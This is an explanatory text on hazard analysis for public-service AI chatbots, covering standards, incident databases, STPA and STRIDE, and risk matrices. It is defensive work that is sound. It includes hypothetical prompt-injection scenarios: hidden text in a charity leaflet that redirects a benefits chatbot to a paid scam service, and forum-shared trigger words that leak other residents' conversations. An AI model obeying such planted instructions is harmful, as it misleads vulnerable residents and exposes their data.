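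The trigger is particularly useful in a combined analysis. A false answer about vouchers might follow from an ordinary question that the model answers badly, an out-of-date web page, or an instruction an attacker has hidden in a document. All three affect the tenant in the same way, so they belong together as triggers of one hazard. Analysts who use STPA, a method for tracing causes, would start from the loss of something a stakeholder values, in this case the tenant's home.

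Khlaaf wants assessors to consider every category and subcategory, including those that do not look like risks. Writing "none found" where that is the result avoids ambiguity. An empty field for disability could mean that the team considered it and found no problem, or that nobody thought about it.

The template does not supply the hazards. Analysts can take them from a standard, from records of past incidents or from a published taxonomy.

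### Hazards from a standard

BS 8611 provides a procedure as well as a list of hazards. The 2016 edition listed 20 ethical hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards included deception, addiction, loss of trust, invasion of privacy and loss of employment, according to Winfield and Winkle. For each hazard, the standard described the risk, suggested ways to reduce it and gave a method for checking that those measures worked.

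*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* describes how designers identify the groups of people or animals that a robot is likely to affect, then analyse the risk to them. In general, the robot should pose no greater ethical risk than a person doing the same job. Designers should remove hazards through design where they can and add safeguards against the rest. They should also consider harm that people only perceive.

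The city chatbot is easy to compare with a person, since its counterpart is a clerk at a counter. The chatbot might be as accurate as the clerk and still fail the comparison on other grounds. A clerk can see that a resident is confused or frightened, and a clerk who misunderstands the voucher rules misleads only the people in one queue.

The 2023 revision changed Clauses 5 and 7 as well as the hazard table. In the 2016 edition, Clause 5 contained ethical guidelines and a list of organisations that could help developers engage with the public, while Clause 7 dealt with checking that a robot meets its ethical requirements. BSI's description of the revision does not list which hazards changed, so the figures of 20 hazards and four groups apply only to the 2016 edition. Researchers already use the new edition. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, for example,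 bases its ethical risk assessment of groups of robots on it.

The 2016 list is weak on security. When Winfield and Winkle assessed their imaginary teddy bear, they had to add two risks themselves, weak security and the lack of data logs for investigating accidents. An analyst who relied on that edition alone could analyse deception and addiction thoughtfully but miss the risk of a stranger watching through the toy's camera.

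*Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* describes how researchers used BS 8611 as their framework when developing a robot for nursing care. They found its structured procedure helpful because it went beyond identifying risks. But it gave little guidance on how to carry out individual steps, and they had to decide for themselves how to involve users.

### Hazards from past incidents

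In June 2024 Stanley and Lettie, who work at the American research organisation MITRE, searched the AI Incident Database for "chatbot" or "LLM" and found 135 incidents. They kept the 52 in which a person had a conversation with a system and its output led, or could have led, to harm. These incidents were the starting point for LILAC, the List of Interventions for LLM-Assisted Chatbots.

LILAC has ten categories of risk. Seven concern the chatbot's output: false information, unintended commitments (such as selling a car for $1), information that helps people do something dangerous or illegal, bad or useless advice, leaks of sensitive data, toxic content, and biased statements. The other three arise because a chatbot can seem like a person. It may take on an inappropriate role, as an AI "priest" called Father Justin did when it claimed to be a real clergyman and offered sacraments. It may also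 form emotional bonds with users or become an object of their violent or abusive fantasies.

Real incidents make a hazard harder to dismiss. A manager who doubts that a chatbot could commit the company to a contract can read about the car dealer. LILAC also has a category for these unintended commitments, which NIST left out of its profile of generative AI risks.

However, LILAC cannot show how an account breach causes an ethical harm. Stanley and Lettie wanted to study the risks of generated text, so they excluded incidents in which the text played no part, including those that were only account breaches. Suppose somebody steals a staff password and reads a year of conversations with the city chatbot. A resident who had asked about debt or immigration status could be humiliated or worse, even though every answer she received was correct. LILAC has a category for leaks, but it covers only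 information that the chatbot itself reveals.

Bias is also hard to find in incident records. Stanley and Lettie attached no incident from the database to their category of biased statements and recommendations, and relied on published research instead. This is unsurprising, because a person who receives a slightly worse answer than somebody else has no way of knowing it. The incidents come from news reports, which tend to cover embarrassing answers that fit in a screenshot. Even the record of a well-known incident may concentrate on the user. For MyCity, LILAC gives the outcome as the consequences of unintentional illegal activity, which describes the landlord's trouble but not the tenant's.

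In the reports of many incidents that affected users' well-being, harm was assumed without firm evidence. LILAC is therefore better for finding hazards than for deciding how serious they are. It also leaves out environmental effects, intellectual property and supply-chain problems, which NIST's profile covers.

Stanley and Lettie collected 30 ways to reduce the risks and arranged most of them by six phases of a conversation. They recommend choosing one risk, considering what could reduce it at each phase, and recording the choices. The table adapts their example of bad advice to MyCity's error about vouchers.

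| Phase | What the city could do about the voucher error |
|---|---|
| Input processing | Recognise questions about housing law and decline them |
| Intent matching | Return an answer about vouchers that a lawyer has already approved |
| Content generation | Tell the model not to give legal advice, and improve its search of city documents |
| Automated review | Ask several models and return the answer that most of them give |
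| Human review | Have a housing officer check the answer, and show the user whether this has happened |
| Presentation to the user | Follow the answer with questions that help the user decide whether it applies |

All six phases end when the user has received a reply, so none of them would help the resident whose conversations were stolen. The safeguards also have uneven support, because Stanley and Lettie linked a safeguard to a risk if they either found evidence of somebody using it for that purpose or could explain to each other why it might reasonably help.

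### Hazards from a joint taxonomy

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) puts attacks and harmful content into one taxonomy. The top level lists 19 objectives, which are what an attacker wants to achieve. The levels below list 40 techniques and 112 more specific subtechniques. For example, "goal hijacking" is an objective, and one of its techniques is indirect prompt injection, which works through planted documents.

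The harmful content falls into 25 categories, including hate speech, self-harm, misinformation and unauthorised legal advice. A joint list makes combinations easier to see, and Chang and colleagues suggest testing whether each method of bypassing a model's safeguards can produce each type of harmful content. They also cover risks that a deployer might not consider, such as tampering with the model's files before the deployer receives them.

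The taxonomy's two halves fit together awkwardly. All 25 content categories appear among the 112 subtechniques, under an objective called "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content". Chang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful output does not always result from an attack, but their taxonomy still lists it among an attacker's goals. Air Canada's error would fall under the same objective, although nobody had attacked the airline. A team that used the taxonomy to plan attack tests could easily forget to ask the system ordinary questions.

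No content category covers biased decisions or emotional dependence on a chatbot, even though Chang and colleagues define AI safety partly as fair behaviour. This is probably because they drew on existing datasets and content filters and considered, among other things, whether a category was practical to detect. A filter can recognise a racial insult in a single reply, but detecting that residents who write in Spanish receive shorter and less accurate answers than those who write in English requires comparing replies.

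Cisco sells security products, and its report includes a table comparing its framework with four alternatives on seven points. Cisco gives its own framework a "yes" on all seven, and gives the alternatives a total of three out of a possible 28. The ratings are not independent, and the report includes no test in which teams used the different frameworks on the same system. The taxonomy can still be useful, but the table is weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete.

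Anyone who uses the taxonomy should record names as well as code numbers, because OB-002 refers to data theft in the main text of the report and to jailbreaks in the appendix. Cisco keeps an updated version of the taxonomy on its website.

### A merged list for the city chatbot

These sources have different gaps, so it is worth using all of them. The city could start with its operational design domain, go through each source, and keep only the hazards that could occur within that domain or when somebody leaves it. The table shows part of the result.

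| Hazard | Who could suffer harm | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misstates a city rule | A landlord who breaks the law and the tenant he turns away | Stanley and Lettie, false information about a policy |
| An outsider reads stored conversations | Residents who asked about debt, health or immigration | Chang and colleagues, credential theft and data exposure |
| A hidden instruction changes the answers | Anyone who asks about that subject | Chang and colleagues, indirect prompt injection |
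| Answers in Spanish are less accurate | Residents who write in Spanish | Khlaaf, language as a protected characteristic |
| A lonely resident becomes attached to the chatbot | The resident | Stanley and Lettie, emotional bonds |
| The city cuts jobs at its call centre | Call-centre staff | BS 8611, loss of employment |
| The city closes its telephone line | Residents without internet access | A conversation with those residents |

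The problems in the last two rows can occur even if the chatbot makes no mistakes. They result from the decision to introduce it, so an analysis of the chatbot's answers alone would miss them.

### Who should take part

Khlaaf says organisations typically divide assessments among people from policy, safety, security, engineering and law. The city would also need someone who answers its telephones, because that person knows what residents ask and how they misunderstand the replies. Khlaaf's list does not include users, but Winfield and Winkle recommend involving potential users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, with psychologists or social scientists to ask the right questions and interpret the answers. They argue that designers cannot rely on their own judgement about psychological harm, because there are no agreed measures for hazards such as excessive trust, and people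 from different cultures may react differently.

This is sensible advice, but there is little direct evidence that affected people find hazards that engineers miss. The nursing-robot project offers some support. Professional nurses in its focus groups identified many risks. Most of their fears were about safety, but they also worried that the robot would increase their workload instead of reducing it, which an engineer who had never worked on a ward might well have overlooked. However, patients and their relatives seldom raised concerns in individual interviews, although the robot would affect them most directly.

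It is hard to know why. Nurses have professional experience to draw on, and people in a group remind one another of problems. Patients may also hesitate to criticise something that their carers seem to want. The comparison didn't include engineers, so it doesn't show what they would have found. But it suggests that a general question such as "Do you have any concerns?" is a poor way to find hazards.

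More specific prompts may help. Menon and colleagues used guidewords, single words that prompt people to imagine a function going differently from what they expect. They applied "more" to their home robot's social function by asking how the robot might exceed or override what its user wanted, and identified seven ethical hazards. The participants thought four of these might have come up anyway and the other three probably would not have. They also found hazards missing from BS 8611. But the participants were judging their own method, and no other group examined the same robot without it.

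The city could use the same prompt with residents, asking what would happen if the chatbot told them more than they had asked for, or told somebody else. It could also have its engineers write their list first, without showing it to the residents until the residents had finished their own. Comparing the two lists would show what each group had missed, and would take perhaps one extra meeting.

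## Tracing the causes, accidental and deliberate

One hazard on the city chatbot's list is that it misstates a city rule. Nobody could fix the problem from that entry alone, because it doesn't include what caused the false answer. Khlaaf similarly complains that published collections of AI harms leave out how a harm would come about in a particular system, what would follow from it and how an analyst could find it.

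### Why part-by-part analysis fits AI poorly

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a machine could fail and what would happen if it did. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces the method to the 1940s and mentions its use in the Apollo programme. FMEA suits machines such as water pumps, whose makers know from measurements how long the valves last and can estimate how often one will stick.

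Khlaaf objects to using FMEA on AI because software does not wear out. A software fault comes from the design and recurs under the same conditions until someone changes the design. If a chatbot's search step always picks the older of two web pages, reinstalling the software will not help. FMEA also focuses on single parts, so it can miss harm caused by interactions between working parts. With machine learning, designers also cannot predict a model's likely failures from its design, because they decide how it learns but not what it learns.

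A chatbot's error rate depends on how people word their questions, which documents the search step finds and which version of the model is running, so a rate measured in March may be a poor guide to the rate in April. The failures can still look random, because the chatbot may answer a question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth.

FMEA is still useful, and Khlaaf accepts it for defects in components as one part of a wider analysis. Rismani and colleagues tried it on text-to-image models alongside a newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They found STPA more structured and better at finding hazards that come from how a company organises its work.

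### Losses and hazards

STPA starts from the harm and works back to its causes. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her co-author John Thomas developed it from an accident model that Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. In that model, safety is a property of the whole system, including its people, and accidents happen when control over the system is inadequate, even if every part is working.

Suppose a council puts a chatbot on its website to tell residents which welfare benefits they may qualify for, and how and when to apply. The chatbot does not decide claims. In STPA's first step, analysts list the losses they want to prevent. A loss occurs when someone or something violates or disregards a stakeholder's values.

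| Loss | Who would object to it |
|---|---|
| A resident goes without money she is entitled to | The resident and her family |
| A resident falls ill because she cannot afford to heat her home | The resident, her family and her doctor |
| A stranger learns about a resident's debts or disability | The resident |
| Some groups of residents get worse advice than others | Those groups |
| The council pays people who do not qualify | Taxpayers |

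The analysis can include ethics because STPA defines a loss broadly. Engineers have mostly used STPA to prevent deaths, injuries and damage to property or the environment, but the definition is not limited to these. The analysis treats all five losses in the table the same way, although only the illness is a safety loss in the traditional sense.

Engineers agree that an aeroplane should not crash, but people disagree about what AI should not do, and STPA cannot settle such disagreements. A very cautious chatbot might save the council money but cost residents money, so the list should include losses to both. Rismani and colleagues reasonably argue that writing down the losses first at least makes omissions visible, so people can object to them.

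The analysts next identify the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For the council, one hazard is that an eligible resident believes she does not qualify while she could still claim. This might do no harm if someone corrects her, such as a sister who works in the benefits office, but the analysts have to assume that nobody will.

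Analysts also draw a boundary around what the designers can control. The council controls the chatbot's instructions, its own web pages and the work of its staff, but not the national rules on benefits or the training of the model it rents.

### The control structure

In the second step, analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller is a person, organisation or program that constrains something else, which STPA calls the controlled process. The controller's commands are control actions, and the information it gets back is feedback. Analysts put the controller with the most authority at the top, so control actions point down and feedback points up.

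In the council's diagram, a benefits manager sets the chatbot's goals, a web team writes its instructions and the pages it searches, the chatbot advises residents, and the residents decide whether to claim. Each controller has a way of making decisions, called its control algorithm, and a picture of the thing it controls, called its process model. The manager's process model is what she believes about the chatbot. The chatbot's process model consists of the conversation, the pages it has retrieved and whatever it retained from training.

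By drawing the diagram, the council would probably notice that some feedback is missing. A resident who is wrongly told that she does not qualify will not claim, so the benefits office never sees her. She will not complain either, because she does not know that the advice was wrong. The manager sees fewer hopeless claims and may conclude that the chatbot is working well.

Deciding where the chatbot belongs in the diagram is also harder than it looks. Rismani and colleagues had the same difficulty with an alarm that warns doctors of possible blood infections in premature babies. If doctors may ignore the alarm, it only gives them feedback, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm controls them and moves above them in the diagram. A council that had closed its telephone line would find it hard to argue that its chatbot only offers information and that residents make up their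 own minds, since many residents would have nobody else to ask.

### One wrong answer with three possible causes

The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. STPA gives analysts four ways to look for them.

| How the control action can be unsafe | Example from the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|
| The controller gives it, and it causes a hazard | The chatbot tells an eligible resident that she does not qualify |
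| The controller does not give it | A resident describes her disability, and the chatbot does not mention disability benefits |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The chatbot rules out a benefit before asking about the resident's children |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The chatbot lists four of the six documents that she needs |

A full description has five parts: the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself, the context and the hazard. For the first row, it might read, "The chatbot gives the advice not to claim housing support when the resident qualifies and has three days left to apply, so that she believes she cannot claim." The context matters because the same advice would be correct for somebody who does not qualify.

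In the fourth step, analysts look for loss scenarios, which are circumstances that could produce the unsafe action. They check the diagram again for poor decision rules, wrong process models, and missing or misleading feedback. At this step, they consider ethical, accidental and deliberate causes together.

The ethical cause might be the manager's target. She judges the chatbot by how many conversations end without a call to her staff, so the web team instructs it to give a firm answer whenever it can. A wrong "no" ends the conversation and counts as a success. The chatbot is working as intended, so a search for faults or intruders would find nothing. Somebody has to ask whether the council should save staff time if that means turning away people who may qualify.

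The accidental cause might be a change in the rules. The government raises the income limit in April, and the web team updates the page the same day, but the chatbot searches a stored copy of the website that refreshes only once a month. For up to four weeks, the chatbot turns away residents whose income falls between the old limit and the new one.

An attacker could use prompt injection to produce the same advice for profit. He could get into the account of a local charity whose leaflets the chatbot also searches, and plant a line of hidden text in one of them. The line would be an instruction to the model to say that the council's scheme is closed and to recommend a private "claims service" that charges £80.

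A test that compared the chatbot's answers with the benefit rules could catch the wrong "no" in all three cases, but it would not show which cause was responsible. Refreshing the stored pages every night would fix the second cause but not the first. The causes can also make each other worse. The attacker's text would probably stay in place longer in a council that counts a refusal as a success, because the number of finished conversations would rise and nobody would investigate.

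Analysts finish by turning the scenarios into requirements. For example, the council could require that every answer about eligibility end with the claim deadline and a telephone number for a member of staff. The surrounding software should add that line, since an attacker who controls the model's reply could leave it out.

### PHASE

Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA for AI in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They first posted it in 2024 and have revised it since. They developed it from three case studies, each divided into three parts.

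| System | Parts they analysed | Unsafe control actions they reported |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm for blood infections in premature babies (Netherlands) | Collecting the data, building the model, use on the ward | 9, 12 and 12 |
| A program that learns how much insulin a patient needs (Canada) | The pump in operation, the design of the program, patient care | 17 for the pump, no total for the others |
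| Text-to-image tools for artists planning a film | Preparing the training data, combining several models in a product, use by a film-maker | 22, 16 and 9 |

The first step of STPA needed the most reinterpretation. PHASE sorts losses into safety losses, poor performance, and social harms such as loss of privacy or diversity. It also draws boundaries around processes, such as preparing data, instead of around the model, because developers told the team that they had little control over what a model had learned.

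In the second step, PHASE lets a component act as a controller in one diagram and a controlled process in another, as the infection alarm does. The third step hardly changed. In the fourth, Rismani and colleagues added loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or new uses change a system after the analysis, so that its safeguards no longer suffice. DPD's chatbot, for example, started swearing after a system update. Rismani and colleagues consider these scenarios unique to AI. That may be too strong, because ordinary software also receives updates, but a deployer that rents its model may not know when it has been updated.

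The text-to-image case is the best evidence that STPA can find ethical hazards. The lead author followed the original procedure there, with no changes to look for social or ethical risks. The losses came from interviews with eight people and a workshop with fifteen, in which artists said they valued creativity, diversity and access for artists of different backgrounds. The analysis then found that overly strict filters on the training data, such as those for non-English or adult content, might remove so much that the data became less diverse. It also raised the possibility, which the team had not seen elsewhere, that filters on English words could affect how the language changes.

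The insulin case was less successful in this respect. Its losses included the patient's comfort and autonomy, and the diagram of the pump showed no direct way for the patient to send feedback to the pump or the dosing program. Even so, the analysis of the pump reported no unsafe control action directly related to social or ethical risks. This is probably because it considered only two hazards, a dose that is too large and a dose that is too small. Neither covers a patient who gets the right dose but has no say in it, and listing a value such as autonomy among the losses achieves little unless a hazard can lead to that loss.

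Something similar happened with the infection alarm. Its list of losses covered life, time, reputation, privacy and quality, but not fairness. The analysis of the model found possible unfair treatment of some groups of patients, but recorded this under the number for loss of quality, with the label "equity". An analyst who worked strictly from the list might not have recorded it.

Rismani and colleagues claim four advantages for PHASE. It examines the system as a whole, takes account of social causes, traces a harm to the people who could prevent it, and can follow a system as it changes. Good examples support the first and third claims. An audit of the infection alarm might find its accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still die because a doctor trusted the alarm too much or misread it. The control structure then helps an analyst work out whether the problem began with the data, the model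 or the way doctors used it.

On social causes, Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot force anyone to be thorough. The claim about change has the least support, because doctors were not yet using the infection alarm to make diagnoses, the insulin program was still in research, and no case summary describes a second analysis after a system had changed.

The researchers piloted PHASE with students on a graduate course about the ethics of intelligent systems, introduced it in workshops and tutorials, and used the feedback to improve the wording. They give no figures on how many hazards the students found, how long the work took or whether two students analysing the same system reached similar results. The pilot therefore shows that people can be taught the method, but not how well they use it.

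### Ethical requirements from E-LENS

*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) uses STPA to derive requirements from ethical principles. Its terms closely follow STPA's: ethical losses, ethical hazards, "unethical AI actions", causal scenarios and ethical constraints. The last step produces requirements, each with a way to check it. These support an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable.

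Their main example is transparency. One loss is that a system can no longer explain its decisions in a way that users understand, and one hazard is that its explanations are wrong. They trace a wrong explanation to four possible causes: the wrong method, the wrong settings, unsuitable data, or missing documentation of the method. One resulting requirement is that the system show how faithful each explanation is, meaning how well it reflects what the model relied on. Developers can test this by calculation.

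That chain could be useful for analysing the benefits chatbot. A resident who hears that her income is too high, when the real problem is a missing document, may give up on a claim she could have fixed in a day. An accuracy test might miss the error, because it is true that she can't claim yet.

But the requirements are weaker than the constraint they come from. The constraint is that the system must not give a wrong explanation, but the first requirement is only that it should display explanations, so a system could meet it by displaying a wrong one. Many of the losses are also missing documents or evaluations rather than harms to people. The first four losses listed for transparency are all losses of documentation, and most of the hazards repeat a loss in slightly different words. Zhou and Chen start from a principle, which partly abandons STPA's practice of starting from what people stand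 to lose.

They also look for unethical actions only by asking what happens if the system does or does not do something. This leaves out timing, so they could easily miss an explanation that reaches a resident after the appeal deadline. They apply the E-LENS platform to a system that shortlists job applicants, but they describe the platform's questionnaires and feedback screens without reporting any problem it found. They include no user study or comparison with another method.

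### Adding attackers

The summaries of the three PHASE cases mention no attacker, although an insulin pump would be an obvious target. STPA's fourth step can cover attackers, but analysts who are thinking about accidents can easily leave them out.

A variant called STPA-Sec makes attacks an explicit part of the analysis. Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*, explain that a successful attack is partly the result of designers leaving out a requirement that would have prevented it. Security and safety specialists can therefore work towards the same requirements, since one requirement can block several causes. For instance, a limit on how far a ship's computer may change the water level in the ballast tanks protects against a hacker, a wrong reading and a pump that runs for too long.

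Analysts can use threat modelling to identify attacks, which STPA-Sec does not supply. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE, a well-known threat modelling method, in 1999. Its name is made from the initials of six types of threat.

| Threat | Meaning | Example from the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be somebody or something else | A copy of the council's website collects residents' bank details |
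| Tampering | Changing data or a system without permission | An intruder edits the page on income limits |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A web editor denies changing the instructions, and there is no log |
| Information disclosure | Revealing confidential information | A stranger reads stored conversations |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Somebody floods the chatbot with messages in the last week for claims |
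| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one should not have | A resident's account gives access to staff records |

Analysts can apply the six types to each component or to each exchange between components. Examining the exchanges is important for a chatbot, because a planted document passes through several parts that are all working normally. Prompt injection does not fit neatly into one category. Hiding text in the charity's leaflet is tampering, but typing an instruction into the chat box is not obviously tampering, since the box is meant for typing. If the instruction makes the chatbot open another resident's file, the result is both elevation of privilege and information disclosure. Which label the analysts choose matters little, as long as they record the attack.

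### Three methods on one ship

Sahay and colleagues applied STPA-Sec, STRIDE and a third method, CORAS, to a model of a computer-controlled ship. In CORAS, experts decide what to protect, then draw diagrams of how threats such as hackers, careless crew members or worn-out components could damage it.

The ship's bridge computer collects data from instruments such as radar and passes instructions to an engine controller. The engine controller can use a pump to change the amount of water in the ballast tanks, which keep the ship balanced. Too much or too little water in the tanks could sink the ship.

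| Method | What it was good at finding | What it missed or left open |
|---|---|---|
| STPA-Sec | Dangerous interactions, such as a pump that runs too long because a message arrives late | How an attacker would break into the engine controller, and threats to confidentiality |
| STRIDE | Attacks on each component, such as false commands to the pump | Accidents and physical faults |
| CORAS | The weaknesses behind an incident, such as untrained crew or a missing check on inputs, and how damage spreads | Threats that the experts did not happen to think of |

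Sahay and colleagues recommend using STRIDE's threats as an input to the other two methods. They tried this with CORAS on the ballast tank, and the combined diagram included an attacker who impersonates the engine controller. This approach seems sensible because STPA-Sec can show why each attack on STRIDE's list matters by linking it to a loss.

The number of findings is a poor guide to which method is best. STPA-Sec produced 17 unsafe control actions for the single command to start the pump, but six of them describe causes, which belong in the fourth step of STPA. Three cover an engine controller compromised by a person, a faulty component or a hacker when it gives the command, and the other three repeat those causes for when it does not.

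The study was not a controlled experiment either. One team applied all three methods to the same ship, so what it learned from one analysis could have influenced the next. The team also gave each analysis a different scope. It examined one command in detail with STPA-Sec, three components with STRIDE, and mainly threats to the ship's availability with CORAS.

A chatbot's deployer should also be careful about copying the team's judgements. Sahay and colleagues rated information disclosure as low risk for all three components because it would not disturb the running of the ship, but for a benefits chatbot it could be one of the worst outcomes. The six categories stay the same, but someone has to reassess what each would mean for the people affected, and STRIDE includes no guidance on how to do that.

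### Grok's instructions

Some causes are hard to classify as accidental, deliberate or ethical. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The next day xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, made at about 3.15 am Pacific time, had bypassed its review process and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

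Outsiders cannot verify most of this account, and xAI did not name the person or give a motive. But the account fits what users saw. A new instruction would explain much better than a defect in the model's training why one subject suddenly turned up in answers to all sorts of questions.

This was not the first such change. In February 2025 Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had changed Grok's instructions without approval so that it ignored sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. By May, xAI had therefore known for about three months that one person could change Grok's public responses without anyone else's approval.

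In STPA, the unsafe control action is that an employee puts new instructions into service without review. The analyst would not need to know the employee's motive, because the same control is missing whether he is malicious, careless or eager to please his employer. A security team that looked only for outsiders could overlook him because he has legitimate access.

Compulsory review would still not stop a company's managers from making its chatbot push a political view. The reviewers would approve the change, and every control would have worked as designed. Analysts would treat this as a hazard only if they counted misleading the public as a loss.

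### Evidence and costs

No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether a joint analysis of ethics, safety and security finds more than separate analyses of the same system. Rismani and colleagues had no comparison group for PHASE, and their earlier study compared FMEA with STPA rather than joint with separate analysis. The ship study also compared methods, and it left out ethics, although the paper suggests that analysts could add privacy.

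Older work on industrial robots has the same gap. Collaborative robots share a workspace with people, so an attacker who changes a speed limit can injure somebody directly, and engineers have good reason to consider safety and security together. Gleirscher and colleagues' *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) reviews ways to do this and lists procedural and technical problems that still needed solving. It does not measure whether considering the two together finds more than considering them separately.

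The case for joint analysis therefore rests on examples and on reasoning about how causes combine. That reasoning is fairly strong for the benefits chatbot, where the manager's target would help to hide an attack. But it doesn't show how often such combinations occur, or whether a joint team would notice this one. Separate teams that exchanged findings every week might do just as well.

The effort required is easier to see. PHASE's lead author spent 30 to 36 hours on the text-to-image case, or 10 to 12 hours on each of its three parts. She already knew the method, and the figure seems to leave out the interviews and the workshop. A council officer with no experience of STPA would need training first and would probably take much longer. PHASE includes templates and a worked example for beginners, but they still need to know the system and be comfortable reasoning about control and feedback.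 They also have to revise the analysis when the control structure changes.

The results depend heavily on the analyst, who chooses the losses, the boundary and the people in the diagram. In the infection case, Rismani and colleagues listed the parents as stakeholders but left them and the nurses out of the ward's diagram to keep it simple. That was reasonable for a demonstration, but in a real analysis it might hide the role of a nurse who notices that a baby looks ill before the alarm sounds. They suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists, which should help but would multiply the hours of work.

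STPA also describes every relationship as control and feedback. This works better for a pump than for a family deciding together whether to claim a benefit, and Rismani and colleagues accept that STPA can miss shared decisions and social influence.

Finally, the method produces a lot of material. The text-to-image case had 47 unsafe control actions. Under PHASE's instructions, each should have at least two to five loss scenarios, which would make 94 to 235 in total. Few deployers could deal with that many at once, so they would have to rank the scenarios.

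## Rating risks of different kinds

A council with about 200 loss scenarios for its benefits chatbot has to decide which to deal with first. Engineers usually make such decisions with a table that ranks each hazard by its severity and likelihood.

### The severity and likelihood table

Khlaaf's table builds on an American military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. It has five levels of likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and four levels of severity.

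| Severity | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, significant loss of a system or asset, irreversible and significant environmental damage |
| 2, critical | Incitement, manipulation or discrimination that may harm people mentally or physically; a consequential error that affects many people; considerable loss of assets |
| 3, major | Injury, or a consequential error that affects a few people; moderate loss of assets |
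| 4, minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm; negligible loss of assets |

An analyst gives each hazard a code for its severity and likelihood, addresses the worst hazards first, and rates each one again once safeguards are in place. Khlaaf, for example, rates biased output from a language model as "critical" and "occasional", which gives it the code 2C. "Occasional" means either a likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in ten, or that the event "will occur several times".

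The example does not specify what the fraction counts. If it counts conversations, a chatbot that holds 100,000 a day would produce between 100 and 10,000 biased answers daily, many more than "several". If it counts systems, fewer than one chatbot in ten would ever show the bias. Analysts need to agree on the unit before they use the table, or two of them can choose the same word and mean very different things.

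The table is quick to use, and it makes people think about severity and likelihood separately. It works best for accidents with a known rate and a single kind of damage.

### Attacks have no stable rate

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 happens to make the council's chatbot print part of another resident's conversation. At 100,000 conversations a day, this happens about once a day. Then somebody posts the triggering words on a forum. Each day 200 people try them and 90% succeed, which adds 180 leaks. The model hasn't changed, but the rate has risen to about one in 550 conversations, so the hazard now falls within Khlaaf's "occasional" band.

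The severity may also rise. A resident who sees a stranger's message by accident will probably just be puzzled, but some of the 200 imitators want the information and will keep it.

Such a jump is hard to forecast even for ordinary software, despite years of data on attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a software vulnerability within the next 30 days. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, tested it and three other rating systems on 600 vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. Of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, fewer than 20% had an EPSS score above 50% at any time before the US government listed them as exploited.

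That result is consistent with accurate forecasts. A forecaster who correctly gives each of 100 vulnerabilities a 10% chance of being attacked should expect attacks on about ten of them, all with low scores. But anyone who waited for a high score before acting would usually have been too late.

Another of the four systems, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), does not require the forecast. Its users record the current state of exploitation (none known, a public method or an active attack) and whether an attacker could automate the attack. The council could do the same instead of guessing the number of imitators. Its leak would start at "none", move to "public" on the day of the forum post, and become "active" when somebody used the words on the chatbot.

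### Averages hide the people who get the worst answers

Suppose that 2% of the chatbot's answers are wrong. This could mean that everyone faces a 2% error rate, but it could also mean that the rate is 1.5% for the 95% of residents who write in English and 11.5% for the 5% who write in Spanish:

0.95 × 1.5% + 0.05 × 11.5% = 2%

Spanish speakers are a twentieth of the users, but if everyone asks equally often, they receive more than a quarter of the errors. The difference grows when people ask more than once. If errors are independent, a resident who asks ten questions has a 14% chance of at least one wrong answer in English and about a 70% chance in Spanish.

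A random test might not reveal this. Of 500 randomly chosen conversations, about 25 would be in Spanish, with perhaps three errors among them, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. The overall error rate can also fall without helping the people who need it most. If the council reduced the English error rate to 1%, the overall rate would fall to about 1.5%, but Spanish speakers would be no better off.

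An analyst can record such differences in Khlaaf's template, but the rating may not reflect them. Her sample entry for the skin-cancer program, which may miss cancers on non-white skin, is rated 2B (critical and probable). The entry leaves open whether "probable" refers to all patients or only to those with darker skin, and the likelihoods for these two groups could be several levels apart.

### Harms without a common unit

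Khlaaf's first severity level includes both death and significant loss of assets, and her second includes both discrimination and "considerable" asset loss. Anyone who uses a single scale has to weigh different kinds of harm against each other like this, but the completed table doesn't show how they did it. An accountant and a tenants' adviser might both accept a rating of "critical" without noticing that they disagree about how large a financial loss is as serious as a given amount of discrimination.

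Some conduct also seems wrong however rarely it happens. Suppose the council sells lenders a list of residents who have asked about debt. Most of the residents would never find out, and many would suffer no measurable loss. An analyst could rate the harm to each as minor and offset it against the income, which might pay for a better chatbot. Supporters of fixed limits reject this calculation. They argue that the council wrongs each resident by making money from the trouble they sought help with, even if the total benefit is large, so it should rule out the sale before scoring any risks.

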